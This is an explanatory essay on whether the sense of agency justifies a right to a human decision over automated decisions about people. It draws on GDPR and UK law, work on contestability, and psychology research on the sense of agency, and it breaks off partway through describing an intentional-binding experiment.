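# Sense of agency as a justification for a right to a human decision

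## What is a right to a human decision?

A right to a human decision is a person's claim to have a human make a decision about them, or review it with the power to change it. The right has become an issue because organisations now use software to decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or a course of treatment. Versions of it appear in data protection law, in treaties and in government guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI). One of several reasons its defenders give is that people need a sense of agency when others make decisions that will shape their lives. A sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world.

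Suppose a payroll manager applies for a job at a large company. She meets every requirement in the advertisement and has done the same work for eight years, apart from an eighteen-month gap when she cared for her father. The company receives thousands of applications and uses a program to score them. The program marks her down for the gap, which puts her score below the cut-off, and within minutes she receives a standard rejection email without anyone at the company having read her application.

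The applicant is the decision subject, the person a decision is about. The recruiter who runs the program and sets its cut-off is the operator, the person who uses or supervises an automated system. Much writing on "human control" of software concerns the operator, for example whether the recruiter understands the scores and can override them. But a recruiter can have complete control of the program while the applicant has no influence on the decision. A right to a human decision belongs to the applicant. It covers life-affecting decisions, those with serious consequences for a person's prospects, such as a decision on a job, loan, benefit, treatment or sentence, but not a program's choice of which film to recommend.

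### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies three main forms of the right in current proposals: a right to contest a machine's decision and have a human review it, a right to opt out of machine decision-making and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from some kinds of decision entirely. Each would do something quite different for the payroll manager.

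A right to contest would help her only after the rejection. She could ask the company to look again, and a recruiter with authority to overrule the program would read her application, hear about her father and perhaps put her on the shortlist. This is probably the cheapest arrangement for the company, since a human reviews only the decisions that people challenge. Most of the burden falls on the applicant, who has to find out that a program rejected her and then ask for a review. The recruiter will know that she has already been rejected once, and has to reconsider her application seriously, which does not always happen.

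With a right to opt out, she could ask for a human before the screening began. A recruiter would then read her application, and the program would never score it. But she must choose before she has any reason to complain, and she may fear that asking for special handling will count against her. Some versions of the right are conditional. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, lists a right to choose contact with a human over a robot, unless competing legitimate grounds override it. A company with thousands of applications would presumably cite cost as such a ground. The guide separately lists another form of the right, to have a person review an AI system's decision.

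Exclusion would take the program out of hiring, or at least out of the decision to reject. A human would read every application, and the payroll manager would not need to know about the right or do anything to use it. She also could not waive it, which would be a loss to an applicant who expects prejudice from recruiters and would prefer a program to decide. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (2025), the bioethicist Peter Douglas defends a version of exclusion for decisions that rest on predicting people's own actions, such as whether a student will drop out, a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend. He argues that nobody should automate these decisions, because the predictions are unreliable and acting on them denies people the chance to do otherwise. His argument covers the payroll manager if her score forecasts whether she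 will stay in the job, but not if the score only checks her certificates.

All three forms presuppose that one can tell a human decision from a machine's, but *The right to human decision* warns that one often cannot. Suppose the program ranks the applicants and a recruiter reads only the top fifty, or the recruiter reads a software-written summary of every application, which leaves out the reason for the gap. In both cases a human signs off the result. Whether the payroll manager has had a human decision depends on how much of the work a law requires that human to do. The paper expects mixed teams of humans and AI to make the distinction even harder to draw.

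### The law from 1978 to Article 22

*From digital rights to international human rights*, a December 2023 survey by Shany, traces the right to a human decision back to a French act of 1978 on data processing and individual liberties, which banned relying solely on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 adopted a version of this rule as a right to opt out. In 2016 the EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so the payroll manager's rejection is a standard case.

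A company may still leave the decision to a program if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Article 22 thus combines two of the forms, since the payroll manager has a right to contest within the exceptions and a stronger right outside them.

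Sources disagree about how strong the right is. Shany calls the basic provision an opt-out rule, while AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls it a general ban on exclusively automated decisions. Under a ban, a company breaks the law as soon as its program rejects an applicant, unless an exception applies. Under an opt-out rule, the applicant has to object first, and most applicants will never do so.

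Other legal systems define the right differently. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and reject the decision if a machine alone made it. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+, a 2018 data protection treaty, protects people from significant automated decisions made without regard to their views, which is closer to a right to a hearing than a right to a human decision. Shany counted 31 ratifications by late 2023, seven fewer than the treaty needs to enter into force. An African Union convention on cyber security and personal data, which also contains the right, entered into force in June 2023.

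A right to an explanation is related to these rights and easy to confuse with them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as Douglas describes it, entitles people to a clear account of the part an AI system played in a decision about them. The payroll manager might learn from such an account that her application failed because of the gap in her career, but no one would have to reconsider the decision.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

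As of early December 2026, the EU has not amended Article 22, but a proposal to do so is well advanced. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. The Commission wanted the article to state the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

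An early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, seemed to drop the change of structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But it keeps a second change, which directly affects hiring. At present, the payroll manager can argue that automated screening was not "necessary" for a contract because a recruiter could have read her application. The May draft would rule out that argument, because the company would not be prevented from leaving the decision to a program just because a human could also take it. She would then have to contest the result instead.

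The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should reach its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

The package's changes to the right of access may matter just as much to people who want to contest a decision. Six Uber drivers used this right under the GDPR to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed amendments to this and three other past cases. They concluded, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder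 to Uncover*, that workers could find such victories harder to repeat, since an employer could resist a request on the ground that the worker only wanted evidence for a dispute. The exercise is hypothetical and the text is still under negotiation, so it cannot show how courts would rule. It does identify a weakness in any right to contest a decision, since a person who cannot learn how a program reached its result has little to put before the human reviewer.

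The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) describes the change as a shift from "can't, unless…" to "can, so long as…". The stricter rules now apply only to significant decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, the law's term for sensitive information such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, a company may use a program alone if it provides safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The employment law firm Littler concludes that employers can now automate their internal decisions far more easily in the UK than in the EU.

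The new articles do not apply retroactively, so the old Article 22 covers a British payroll manager who was rejected in January 2026. A month later, the company could lawfully have let the program reject her, provided that it used no sensitive data and gave her a way to challenge the result. In effect, the UK has replaced a prohibition with a right to contest the decision. How demanding that right will be depends partly on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which opened a consultation on the guidance on 31 March 2026.

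### An emerging human right?

Legislatures grant all of these rights and can take them away. Shany argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right under international law. Such a right would belong to every person regardless of status or conduct, nobody could revoke it, and states would have a duty to protect it, including against private companies. The payroll manager could then appeal to it even in a country without an Article 22. As evidence, Shany points out that the right has spread from data protection statutes into documents with a constitutional tone, such as digital rights charters in Italy, Portugal and Spain and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Shany also notes that the lawmakers who propose it appeal to values that human rights law already protects, such as equality, due process and dignity.

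Support for the right is broad. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among its endorsers, which together govern most of the world's population. But many of these endorsements are ethics guidelines, which do not give a rejected applicant grounds to sue. Shany concedes that the texts also differ in which decisions they cover, how much human involvement they require, and whether they provide a ban, an opt-out or an appeal, so counting them together overstates the agreement. He also finds the right hard to derive from any existing human right, so states would have to accept a new one.

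Since 2023, the British reform and the Commission's proposal have both loosened the rule that had served as the model for much of this law. In a later white paper, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) found that states had made few if any effective adjustments of international human rights law to AI. He noted that many human rights advocates resist new rights for fear of "rights inflation", and he recommended starting with non-binding principles. On this evidence, the right is a widely shared aspiration with firm legal force in some places, but its status as a universal human right is still a prediction.

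A right to a human decision also differs from the demand that humanity keep control of AI, which concerns what AI systems as a whole may do and who can correct them or shut them down. Either can be met without the other. The screening program in the payroll manager's case is under human control, since the company can alter or delete it at any time, but she still has no human decision. Conversely, a country could guarantee every job applicant a human reader and do nothing about the dangers of far more powerful systems. Some documents fall in between, such as the EU's 2022 declaration on digital rights, which includes a commitment to human supervision of algorithms that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. Such supervision may protect the payroll manager, but it need not give her any claim of her own.

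### The usual justifications

Why should she have such a claim? Defenders of the right usually rely on accuracy, dignity, accountability or agency.

The argument from accuracy is that a human can catch mistakes and unfair patterns that a program misses, such as a penalty for having cared for a parent. This argument depends on whether humans in fact do better than AI. Shany observes that people may have good grounds to insist on AI where it does better, and the legal scholar Aziz Huq bases a critique of the right on that possibility. The argument from dignity is that a machine without empathy treats a person as a bundle of data. For this reason, *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) reserves the final say or review for humans in employment, credit and health care. The argument from accountability is that somebody must answer for a decision, since a person who cannot identify who wronged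 her may have no effective remedy.

Agency appears in the literature in more than one form. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on why the law requires decision-makers to give reasons, treats giving reasons partly as a way to respect the autonomy of the person concerned. A company could show the payroll manager that respect whether or not she felt it. The agency argument starts instead from her experience. It holds that people need a sense of agency over decisions that affect their lives, and that this need justifies a right to a human decision.

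## How does the argument from agency run?

The agency argument belongs to a wider debate about what an organisation owes people when software makes decisions about them. A common answer has been that it owes them an explanation. *Beyond explainability* (2021), by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, adds the requirements that someone can justify the decision and that the person affected can contest it.

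### Explaining, justifying and contesting

Suppose the payroll manager asks the company why it turned her down. The company would explain the decision by telling her that the program took off points for eighteen months without paid work. It would justify the decision by telling her why that is a good rule for choosing payroll staff, perhaps because payroll law changes every year and people out of work fall behind. She could contest the decision by replying that she kept up with the changes while she cared for her father, or that the rule penalises carers, and someone with the power to change the result would have to address her reply.

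According to *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), Henin and Le Métayer treat an explanation as a transfer of knowledge from the system to the person who asks. It is descriptive and intrinsic, meaning that it describes how the system works and need not refer to anything outside it. A justification is normative and extrinsic, because it must refer to something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle, to show that the outcome is good. Schmude et al. (2025) separate explanation from contestability by purpose, since explanation helps people understand a system and contestability lets them challenge and appeal its decisions.

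A loan example from Tajouri and colleagues shows why a perfectly good explanation may not be enough. A bank's program estimates the risk that an applicant will default, on a scale from 0 to 1. A technique called SHAP splits the estimate into contributions, starting from the program's average output of 0.4. The applicant's low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job takes off 0.1:

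0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The bank refuses the loan because 0.8 is above its limit. The applicant now knows what counted against him and by how much. But suppose he missed those payments during a short illness and has paid on time ever since, as an applicant in another of their examples did. He will want to know why the defaults should still count for so much, and he cannot learn that from the arithmetic.

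Henin and Le Métayer's companion framework, Algocate, lets people question a decision system directly and get answers fitted to their questions. Tajouri and colleagues use another loan example to illustrate the kind of justification Henin and Le Métayer have in mind. A bank refuses the loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of her income, a limit it bases on national credit regulation. She objects that she has just found a permanent job and will earn more. The bank replies that the limit protects borrowers from taking on too much debt, and that it must hold every applicant to the same standard. The bank has explained and justified its decision and let her object, but it still refuses the loan.

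Unlike Henin and Le Métayer, Tajouri and colleagues think that a justification need not cite an outside norm and that it involves a search, through argument, for reasons the person affected can accept. They admit that this leaves room for pretexts. A company that rejects everyone from outside a wealthy neighbourhood could say that it hires locally to support the community, and some applicants would believe it. Henin and Le Métayer's stricter requirement seems safer here, because applicants could at least hold the company to a norm such as a ban on discrimination.

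Since 2018, for example, France's national admissions platform, Parcoursup, has matched school leavers to university courses with the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a well-studied method for pairing two sides according to their preferences. Tajouri and colleagues report that the support the platform offers applicants focuses on how the algorithm is designed, and officials add that the system complies with the law. Neither response addresses the usual complaint that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice. Regional education authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. A single university department can receive another 500 to 1,000, and some universities answer these automatically with standard text, so a rejected student who writes to a professor may not get a reply from a person.

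Other writers have also concluded that people need reasons they can dispute. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people need to know the rationale for a decision, as well as how the system works, in order to contest it. The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that explaining why a decision is correct does more to make it contestable than disclosing how the algorithm works. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) derives the duty to justify from democratic politics, where those who hold power owe others reasons that those others could reasonably accept. None of these arguments depends on whether anyone feels in control. They would support a duty to justify decisions even to a person who had no wish to influence them.

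### A score for donated hearts

Henin also worked on the score that allocates donated hearts in France, where the stakes are far higher than for a loan. He worked with the Agence de la biomédecine, the public body responsible for transplants, and in 2021 published an article whose title translates as "Entrusting a life-or-death decision to a machine".

Before January 2018, the allocation rules treated patients in immediate danger of death separately from everyone else on the list. The score that replaced those rules puts candidates on a common scale. An early edition of the Agence de la biomédecine's *Guide du Score Cœur* divides the calculation into four steps: a cardiac risk index, a raw composite score, a weighted composite score and the national score for allocating hearts. The agency's *Guide du score cœur* (2023) says the allocation must be equitable towards patients and regions and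 get the most benefit from each heart. It must also be transparent, with criteria as objective as possible, and realistic about the logistics of removing and transplanting an organ.

The four steps in these documents could explain to a patient why she ranks below someone else, for instance because her risk index is lower. The four aims are standards from outside the calculation, so they could justify the ranking, and she could also use them to argue that the score gives some factor too much weight.

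Contesting the result is harder than in the loan case, because a donated heart will not keep while a committee reviews who should have it, and if one patient wins her appeal, another goes without. In practice, a patient could challenge the data in her file before a heart becomes available, or challenge the rule afterwards for everyone's benefit, but she could hardly challenge the decision itself. Any argument for giving people a sense of agency over life-affecting decisions has to account for decisions like this one, where no patient can have much control and treating all patients alike matters a great deal.

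### Is contestability an end or a means?

If contestability is valuable in itself, it doesn't need an argument from agency, because nobody has to show that it gives people anything further.

In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on eight voluntary principles for AI. One was contestability, which it defined as an efficient process for people to challenge the use or output of an algorithm that affects them. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that discussed contestability, appeals or redress. Companies and academics wrote most of them, so the study is better evidence of how institutions think about contestability than of what rejected applicants want.

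Many respondents accepted contestability as an end in itself, mostly without saying why, though a couple called the ability to contest important decisions a democratic right. Many others saw it as a means. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University wrote that it matters only to the extent that it contributes to accountability. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, described contestability and redress as mere opportunities for people to exercise their autonomy for their own benefit. Lyons and colleagues point out that the classification has practical effects. A company can hardly ignore contestability if it is a principle in its own right, but if it only serves transparency, the company may decide that an explanation is enough.

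If a right to contest decisions exists to give people a sense of agency, a company could replace that right with anything else that gives them as strong a sense of it.

Some of the responses come close to the agency argument. In Lyons and colleagues' summary, the ability to contest lets people "take back a little control" from more powerful decision-makers. One respondent claimed that everyone has a right to a final decision by a person. Lyons and colleagues also suggest seeing contestability as a way to exercise autonomy, which they find consistent with the origins of the GDPR's Article 22. According to legal research they cite, the main worry behind the article's 1995 predecessor was that automated profiling might weaken people's influence over decision processes that significantly affect them.

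Influence and control, however, are facts about a person's position, and she can have or lack them without feeling anything. The same is true of autonomy. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) quotes Henin and Le Métayer, who list "loss of autonomy" beside discrimination as a risk that automated decisions pose to individuals. The mention is brief, and it takes several more steps to get from there to a right based on the sense of agency.

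### The four premises

Reconstructed from remarks like these, the agency argument has four premises:

1. People have a strong interest in a sense of agency over life-affecting decisions.
2. Full automation weakens that sense of agency.
3. A human decision, or a claim to one, restores it.
4. The interest is weighty enough to impose duties on those who make the decisions.

If all four premises are true, organisations have a duty to provide a human decision, and the people they decide about have a corresponding right. The premises need very different kinds of support, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

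The claim that people have an interest in a sense of agency needs defending, though it may look obvious. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (2023) simply asserts that people have "an innate need to control the course of their lives". *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, found that some papers treated agency or autonomy as a basic human need, but that a majority (90 papers) valued it for what it brings, such as well-being or enjoyment of a game. Most of this research is about people using a product, and someone who wants control over a game or a phone need not have the same interest in controlling what an employer decides about her.

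The right also cannot rest on an interest in complete control. A defendant might like to choose his own sentence, but hardly anyone thinks courts should let him. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say how much agency people need over decisions that properly belong to someone else. They also need evidence that people are worse off without that agency, since a preference for control alone would be a weak basis for a right.

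Automation doesn't weaken the sense of agency by definition, because the person affected by a decision may have had no control to lose. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) write in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* that algorithmic decision-making transfers control over decisions from humans to the machine, but their study is about users who choose whether a human or an algorithm should decide. The payroll manager had no such control. When the company bought its program, control passed from the recruiter to the software.

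If she has lost something, it must be subtler. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* lists four things that affect how much control a person has: whether she has relevant actions to take, whether they affect the outcome, whether she can predict their effect, and whether she can trace what caused the result. The payroll manager can still write a good application, and what she writes still affects her score. But she could not have predicted that the gap would lead to her rejection, and she cannot trace the cause from a standard email. Software may well make both problems worse, but a recruiter who skimmed her application for thirty seconds and never replied would leave her knowing just as little. Supporting this premise would require comparing people judged by software with people judged by humans, where both groups received the same outcome and the same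 information. Studies of operators cannot provide this comparison, because an operator who hands a task to a machine gives up control that she actually had.

The claim that a human decision restores the sense of agency could mean two things. The human decision itself might restore it, or knowing that one could ask for a human decision might be enough, as an employee may feel more secure for having a right of appeal that she never uses. An experiment could test either possibility, but it would also have to test cheaper remedies, because the argument works only if human involvement does something that they would not.

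There are other ways to give people some control over automated decisions. Lyons and colleagues describe a tool that gives a rejected applicant a "flipset", a list of changes that would reverse the program's decision. A borrower who learns that another 100 euros a month would get her the loan has something to aim for, with no human involved. The payroll manager would gain less, because she cannot undo eighteen months of caring for her father. A flipset also assumes that the program was right. In a later article for a general audience, Lyons and colleagues suggest letting people check and correct the information a system uses, to give them some control over the outcome before any appeal. If that worked as well as a human reviewer, the agency argument would support a right to correct the record, but not a right to a human decision. In its response to the Australian consultation, a policy centre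 at the University of Queensland asked why it matters whether a person or an algorithm decided, as long as the decision has a sound basis and can be appealed.

Giving reasons is another alternative. *The Case Against Explainability* suggests that giving reasons may show people even more respect when no appeal is possible, as with a supreme court's judgment, because the losing side can still criticise the decision in public. A defender of the agency argument could reply that being respected is different from having a sense of control. That reply is fair, but it leaves the defender with much less in common with people who defend the right on grounds of dignity.

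No experiment can show that the interest in agency is strong enough to impose duties. On one common view of rights, a person has a right when an interest of hers is strong enough to justify holding others to a duty. But even a very strong interest may not be enough, since the payroll manager has one in getting the job and the company still has no duty to hire her. The burden on other people also counts, including the harm to other applicants if human reviewers make more mistakes than the program. It may also matter who decides. Two academics told the Australian consultation that government decisions call for a higher standard, because the state is powerful and people cannot take their business elsewhere. The software company Adobe warned that internal reviews could be a burden for small firms. The interest in agency may therefore be strong enough to impose a duty on a benefits office but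 not on a shop with six employees.

### Another human in charge

The argument is weakest where it claims that a human decision restores the sense of agency. Suppose the payroll manager asks for a human decision, and a recruiter considers her file and decides. The recruiter now has the control that the program had before. The payroll manager has none, since the recruiter can turn her down just as the program did. A right that gave her control over the decision would have to let her decide whether she is hired.

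This objection applies more strongly to some forms of the right than to others. If an applicant contests a rejection or opts out of automated screening, a human reads her application because she asked. She can reasonably feel that she caused the review, whatever she feels about its result. Exclusion, such as a ban on automated hiring, requires no action from her, so the agency argument supports it least, even though it protects the most people. Someone who favours such a ban will probably need a different argument, such as one from accuracy or dignity.

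Even a successful challenge may leave a person with little control. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with tax records and sent people notices of debts they supposedly owed. The government removed human oversight from the scheme in 2016, according to Collins and colleagues, and many of the debts were based on averaged income figures that did not show what people had earned while on benefits. Some people appealed to a tribunal and had their debts overturned. Many others never contested theirs, Lyons and colleagues report, and the scheme kept running until a class action led the government to concede that it was unlawful. People who won their appeals got the right result from another official but had no say in whether the government kept sending the notices.

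Defenders of the argument can reply that a person may have real influence on someone else's decision. A recruiter can listen to the payroll manager's account of the gap and change her mind because of it, which the screening program could not do. This influence would support the agency argument only if it increased the payroll manager's sense of agency, and did so more than software that let her correct her own file.

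## What is a sense of agency, and how is it measured?

Psychologists have mostly studied the sense of agency in small actions, such as pressing a key and hearing a tone a quarter of a second later. The payroll manager, by contrast, spends an evening on her application. After she submits it, a program or a recruiter makes a decision she cannot see, and then the company replies. Laboratory findings may still apply to her, depending on how researchers define the sense of agency and what their measures detect.

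### The comparator model

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, illustrate this explanation, the comparator model, with someone who wants to turn on a light:

1. She forms an intention, which includes the effect she wants to perceive, a lit room.
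2. Her brain works out a command that will move her hand to the switch, and sends it to her muscles.
3. Her brain also uses a copy of the command, the efference copy, to predict what she will perceive when she presses the switch.
4. She presses it and observes what happens.
5. Her brain compares the observed effect with the predicted one. If they match, she experiences the light as her own doing. If the room stays dark, or the light is an odd colour, the mismatch weakens her sense of agency, and a bigger mismatch weakens it more.

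The model explains several findings, such as that people feel less control when the effect of an action comes late or appears in the wrong place. It less easily explains an experiment that Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) cite against it in *The experience of agency*. Participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be and made a series of movements. When participants heard an instruction before each movement, they reported a strong sense of agency over it. They had sent no command to their muscles, so their brains had no copy of a command on which to base a prediction.

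The psychologist Daniel Wegner, who worked on that experiment, thought that people infer their agency from what they notice. On his account, a person feels most strongly that she caused something when she thought about it beforehand, it matched what she had in mind, and nothing else is likely to have caused it. Synofzik and colleagues reply that such an inference is too slow, because the brain has to distinguish the sensations a person produces from all others while she is still moving. Crickets can also make this distinction, presumably without reasoning about causes.

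Synofzik and colleagues therefore combine the two accounts. They propose that the brain uses several cues to judge who did something, and gives more weight to those that are more reliable at the time. Predictions from motor commands usually get the most weight, because they are fast and precise. When they are weak or missing, the brain relies more on other cues, such as what the person sees, what she believes about the situation and whether she likes the result. In one of the studies they cite, a hint about the coming effect influenced people whose movements were passive more than people who moved voluntarily.

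A job applicant has no motor prediction about a hiring decision. If her brain weighs cues as it does for hand movements, her sense of agency over the decision must depend on other cues, perhaps how the letter is worded or whether she got the job. This is a long extrapolation, but if it is right, a company could change how much control its applicants feel without changing how it chooses between them.

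### Feeling and judgement

Synofzik and colleagues distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency, which they say neither older account does. The feeling is an automatic sense that one is, or is not, the source of a movement or its effect, and it requires no concepts or reflection. The judgement is a belief about who did something. It usually starts from the feeling but also draws on context, background knowledge and social norms. Someone who hears a cup fall behind her may have no feeling of having knocked it over but still conclude that she must have, because nobody else is in the room.

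The comparator model is a theory of the feeling of agency, while Wegner's evidence is mostly about judgements of agency. Synofzik and colleagues doubt that the model can explain the judgements, or that Wegner's evidence can explain the feeling.

The payroll manager has a feeling of agency when she clicks "submit" and the page changes. If she gets an interview days or weeks later and believes that her explanation of the gap made the difference, she is making a judgement of agency, based on whatever she knows about how the company decides. The agency argument is almost entirely about such judgements, because people seldom learn the outcome of a life-affecting decision quickly enough to feel that they caused it.

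### Decisions, actions and outcomes

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides the sense of agency into three levels according to what a person experiences agency over. Decision-level agency is the experience of making up one's own mind, including deciding not to act. Action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing something in the outside world. A decision leads to an action and the action to an outcome, but a person can have one without the next, as when someone decides not to send an angry email and makes no movement.

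Kong is mainly concerned that researchers have neglected the decision level just when generative AI is starting to influence people's choices while they are still making them. She cites evidence that researchers could measure agency at that level. In a 2021 experiment, people reported about as much agency over a sound when they believed one of their thoughts had triggered it as when they believed a movement had.

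The payroll manager has decision-level agency even though the company decides on her application, because Kong defines that level by a person's own decisions and she chose to apply. She also typed the application and sent it. From her point of view, the company's decision is an outcome, something in the outside world that her action may or may not have influenced. She lacks outcome-level agency. An applicant who let a chatbot decide which jobs she should go for might have outcome-level agency but lack decision-level agency.

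Kong reports that researchers have studied the outcome level far more than the others. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, go further and argue that the standard experiments study only agency over events, even though the comparator model grew out of work on the sensations that belong to a movement itself. These experiments are less relevant to decision subjects than their focus on outcomes might suggest, because the outcomes are tones, flashes and moving cursors, and no one decides whether a participant's keypress should produce a tone.

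### Actual control

How much control a person feels is a different matter from how much she has. Psychologists who study learning call an outcome contingent on an action if the action makes it more likely, as Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, explain. If the outcome is equally likely either way, it is not contingent on the action at all. This gives a simple measure of actual control:

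actual control = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The first term is the probability of the outcome if the person acts, and the second is its probability if she does not.

Suppose the screening program rejects 200 applicants who have gaps like the payroll manager's. The company picks 100 of them at random and offers them a human review, which they all request. Twelve of them reach the shortlist. Of the other 100, two reach it anyway, because some candidates drop out and the company goes further down its list. The control that requesting a review gives these applicants over being shortlisted is

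0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10

If the recruiter always confirmed the program's result, only two of the first 100 would get through, as in the other group, and the difference would be zero. It would be negative if recruiters penalized applicants for asking. If the company offered software that let applicants correct their files and then scored them again, and 17 in 100 reached the shortlist, the difference would be 0.15. The software would then give applicants more control than the human reviewer does.

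The company has to choose the 100 at random because applicants who ask for a review unprompted may have stronger cases. Some of them would have done better without the review, so a simple comparison would overstate the review's effect.

How much control a person has also depends on the outcome. If the company grants every request for a review and reviews no one else, an applicant has complete control over whether a human reads her file (1 − 0 = 1) but very little over whether she gets an interview. Anyone who claims that a right to a human decision gives people control should therefore specify what they control. One limit of the formula is that it counts influence a person doesn't know about and so cannot use. If the program favoured applications in a certain font, applicants would have some control over their scores without knowing it.

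### When feeling and fact come apart

In a 1975 paper, the psychologist Ellen Langer named the best-known mismatch the illusion of control. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket, while others took the one they were handed. When Langer later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Choosing a ticket didn't affect the chance of winning, so by the formula it gave them no control. In another experiment, people bet more on a draw of cards against an awkward opponent than against a confident one, as if skill affected the draw.

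Langer inferred what people felt from the prices they asked for their tickets, but there are other possible reasons for those prices. A person may grow attached to a ticket she picked, or expect to regret selling it if it wins. In more recent experiments, researchers ask people directly what they feel.

Schreiner and colleagues had people aim at a target on a screen by moving a pen across a tablet. A cover hid their arms and the cursor was invisible, so they relied on the screen to learn whether they had hit the target. It turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but on some trials the experimenters reversed the colours. After some trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour. The comparator model predicts that people who had moved badly would feel little agency over an undeserved green target, because their motor commands would have led them to expect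 red. But the ratings depended on whether the target turned green, and hardly at all on whether the movement had been good enough. The data from the first experiment fitted this pattern better than the comparator model's prediction by a factor of more than 10^116.

Each of the two experiments had only sixteen participants, though each participant completed 480 trials. The false feedback was also limited to narrow hits and near misses, where people could hardly have been sure how well they had aimed. Within these limits, the result suggests that people feel more agency when they get what they wanted. This complicates research on decisions, because an applicant who gets the job may feel that she had more influence than one who doesn't, even if neither had any. Schreiner and colleagues mention a similar finding that people take the blame for typing errors inserted without their knowledge and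 take credit for corrections they never made.

Engineers can deliberately strengthen people's sense of agency over movements that a device causes. In two studies of electrical muscle stimulation, a device moved people's muscles before they could respond to an event themselves. When the researchers delayed the stimulation slightly, people felt a stronger sense of agency, even though the device still acted before they could.

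These two studies come from human-computer interaction (HCI), where "agency" can mean either the experience of agency or agency itself. Bennett and colleagues' review, *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, covered 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. Only 58 explicitly defined agency or autonomy. Another 47 implied a meaning, and in 55 the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. Many papers used the two words interchangeably.

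Bennett and colleagues classified 80 of the papers as dealing only with what they call material agency, such as whether a disabled person can travel alone or a worker can turn down a task. They classified 46 as dealing only with experience and 33 as dealing with both, though few of the papers drew this distinction. In 41 papers, autonomy depended partly on whether an outcome suited a person's values and goals, even if she had no part in bringing it about. In that sense, a company could increase the payroll manager's autonomy by giving her a job she wanted, even if it chose her arbitrarily.

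The review also grouped the papers by time-scale. Thirteen concerned interactions that last a few seconds at most, 113 concerned episodes of up to a few hours, and 77 concerned days or longer (some papers covered more than one). A rejection that ends a job search or a tenancy belongs in the last group, but the most developed laboratory measure of the sense of agency works only for interactions of a few seconds at most.

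### Intentional binding

People asked how much control they felt may give the answer that seems reasonable or flattering. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and his colleagues at University College London found that people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Haggard named this intentional binding. It seemed to avoid the problem with self-reports, and many researchers have since used the size of the distortion to measure how much agency people feel.

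In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002), nine people watched an on-screen clock whose hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. Psychologists call this a Libet clock, after Benjamin Libet, who used one in the 1980s to study when people become aware of their intentions. In some blocks of trials, participants pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In others, they heard a tone and reported its time. These reports provided a baseline, needed because everybody reads such a clock slightly early or late. In the remaining blocks, each key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants judged the time of either the press or the tone.

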